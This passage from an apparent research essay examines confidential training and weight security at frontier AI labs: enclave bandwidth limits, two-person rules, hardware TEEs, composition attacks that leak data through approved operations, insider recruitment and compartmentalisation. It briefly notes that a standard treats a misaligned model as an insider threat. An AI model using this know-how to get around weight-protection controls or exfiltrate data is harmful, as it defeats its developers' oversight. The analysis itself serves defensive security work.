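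Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data. The limit should hold even if an attack goes unnoticed, provided the weights are much larger than the output people need. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the exact limit. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to share a network connection, so any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible.

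The standard also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, and only those at the highest may enter the protected buildings without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Some operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the highest level. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet staff well enough without government help.

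The draft contains no guidance on debugging, but its rules would change how engineers respond to a stalled run. An engineer on call at night couldn't log in from home, because the network has no outside connection. She would have to travel to a protected building and might need an escort. The standard bans notebooks and other interactive coding environments in the enclave, so she would have to use diagnostic programs that were already tested and signed. At Lablup, where no such rules applied, failures at night and on weekends already caused long delays.

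These rules come closer to excluding staff than "vetted staff inside a perimeter" suggests. Someone at the highest sensitivity level may stand next to the machines and still have no approved program that prints a tensor. Whether engineers can read plaintext depends on which programs the reviewers sign.

Outside the enclaves, on the rest of the air-gapped network, researchers and their AI models may run code that hasn't passed full human review, as long as the environment is confined. They could reproduce a hang there with random weights or a small model. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out only totals or extracts, which would suit a program that analyses telemetry from every GPU.

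AI models could also do some of the debugging. The draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific countermeasures to later versions. The draft therefore offers little guidance to a laboratory that lets an agent read tensors inside an enclave.

NVIDIA's confidential mode provides less hardware protection than the standard calls for. Under the standard, an accelerator should control access to its own memory and check the code it runs, even if an attacker has taken over the host. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the CPU for this, and that makers of commercial chips don't promise protection against physical attacks.

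Signing each operation isn't enough either, because a compromised host can run approved operations in an unapproved order so that together they leak data (a composition attack). An accelerator could check the order, or engineers could merge many operations into one larger program and verify the whole. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether this is feasible for training and interpretability work, and whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Both uncertainties support the hardware explanation.

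### What laboratories have asked for and done

In May 2024, OpenAI's post *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* called for extending trusted computing from processors to AI accelerators. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU, and only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. The post focused on protecting weights and the data that users send to a model, so it is evidence of interest in confidential hardware but not of demand for confidential training.

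When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it put more emphasis on restricting outgoing data and approving access. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold the company's model weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic reasoned, as RAND had, that the large size of the weights helps the defender. These measures don't require a TEE, and they let engineers keep their usual tools inside the protected systems.

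The February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends security roughly equivalent to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND's SL4 includes confidential computing, so a laboratory that followed this recommendation closely would eventually have to consider it. The framework doesn't explain how engineers would operate a training run under such rules.

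Laboratories may not have reached the level at which RAND calls for confidential computing. Thiergart (2025) estimated in a May talk, *Security*, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. A security team at that stage has cheaper work to do first, such as removing stray copies of the weights and reducing the number of people who can read them. If so, demand for confidential computing is weak now but could grow as laboratories move up the scale.

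Adoption of confidential training may grow too slowly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but that market forces alone won't produce enough security. If that is right, low adoption shows only that laboratories don't yet find confidential training worth the cost, not that it is unnecessary.

The suggestion by Pattern Labs and Anthropic that owners might hide weights from their own staff shows at least some interest in confidential training.

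### Has anyone blamed debugging?

No laboratory or engineer appears to have publicly named debugging as the reason for not training in a TEE. The closest statements concern related problems. RAND observes that debugging software conflicts with its limits on weight access. As an example for SL5, it says staff would be forbidden to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault. Red Hat raised a question about debugging confidential containers, but it concerned ordinary cloud software.

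This silence is evidence against the debugging explanation, though not strong. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 standard, which invites comments on operational problems and lists many open questions, none of them about debugging. If debugging problems had already stopped a laboratory from adopting confidential training, somebody would probably have raised them there.

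On the other hand, laboratories rarely explain why they decided against a security measure, and engineers who have never tried to run a large job in a TEE have no failure to report. The productivity complaints that RAND recorded may also include complaints about debugging. The debugging explanation therefore remains possible, but it is based on how engineers work, not on laboratories' statements about confidential training.

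### Guarding the perimeter instead

A laboratory can protect plaintext by controlling the building, the staff and the outgoing connections, while leaving the data readable inside. Engineers can still use their debuggers and profilers, training avoids the slowdown from encryption, and the method works on chips without a confidential mode. It relies on the weights being too large to memorise or to send out over a low-bandwidth connection.

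The main objection is that insiders can still read everything. RAND warns that recruiting an employee is easier than most people assume, because a spy can hide whom he works for and pretend to share the employee's cause. For example, he could tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that a leak would slow it down. Anthropic accepted part of this risk in its May 2025 standard, where it excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights from the threats it promised to stop.

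Requiring two people to be present and limiting how much data can leave the perimeter is a good defense of weights against a single insider. It doesn't work for short secrets, such as a patient's record or an encryption key, which a person can remember or copy onto paper. Staff exclusion protects these secrets in a way that a guarded building can't.

Algorithmic insights are harder to protect with either method. A TEE can hide a running program from the data-centre operator, but not from the engineers who wrote it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartments, which divide knowledge so that no employee has all of it. At the fourth of their five levels, the operating system stops even privileged users from attaching a debugger to a program in another compartment. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

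Compartments could hinder debugging more than a TEE would. The summation bug in GPT-4.5's training, for example, would have been even harder to find if one team had known only the code and another only the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the strictest rules, even when systems are down.

A perimeter is also difficult to build around rented machines. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can provide the separation that SL4 requires, although a specialised one might. A laboratory that owns its data centre can guard the building or encrypt the memory, but one that rents has a stronger reason to encrypt. RAND's SL4 and the SL5 standard call for both measures, so that an attacker who gets past the guards still can't read the memory.

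The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that the costs would be high, but they differed on whether a particular laboratory's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.
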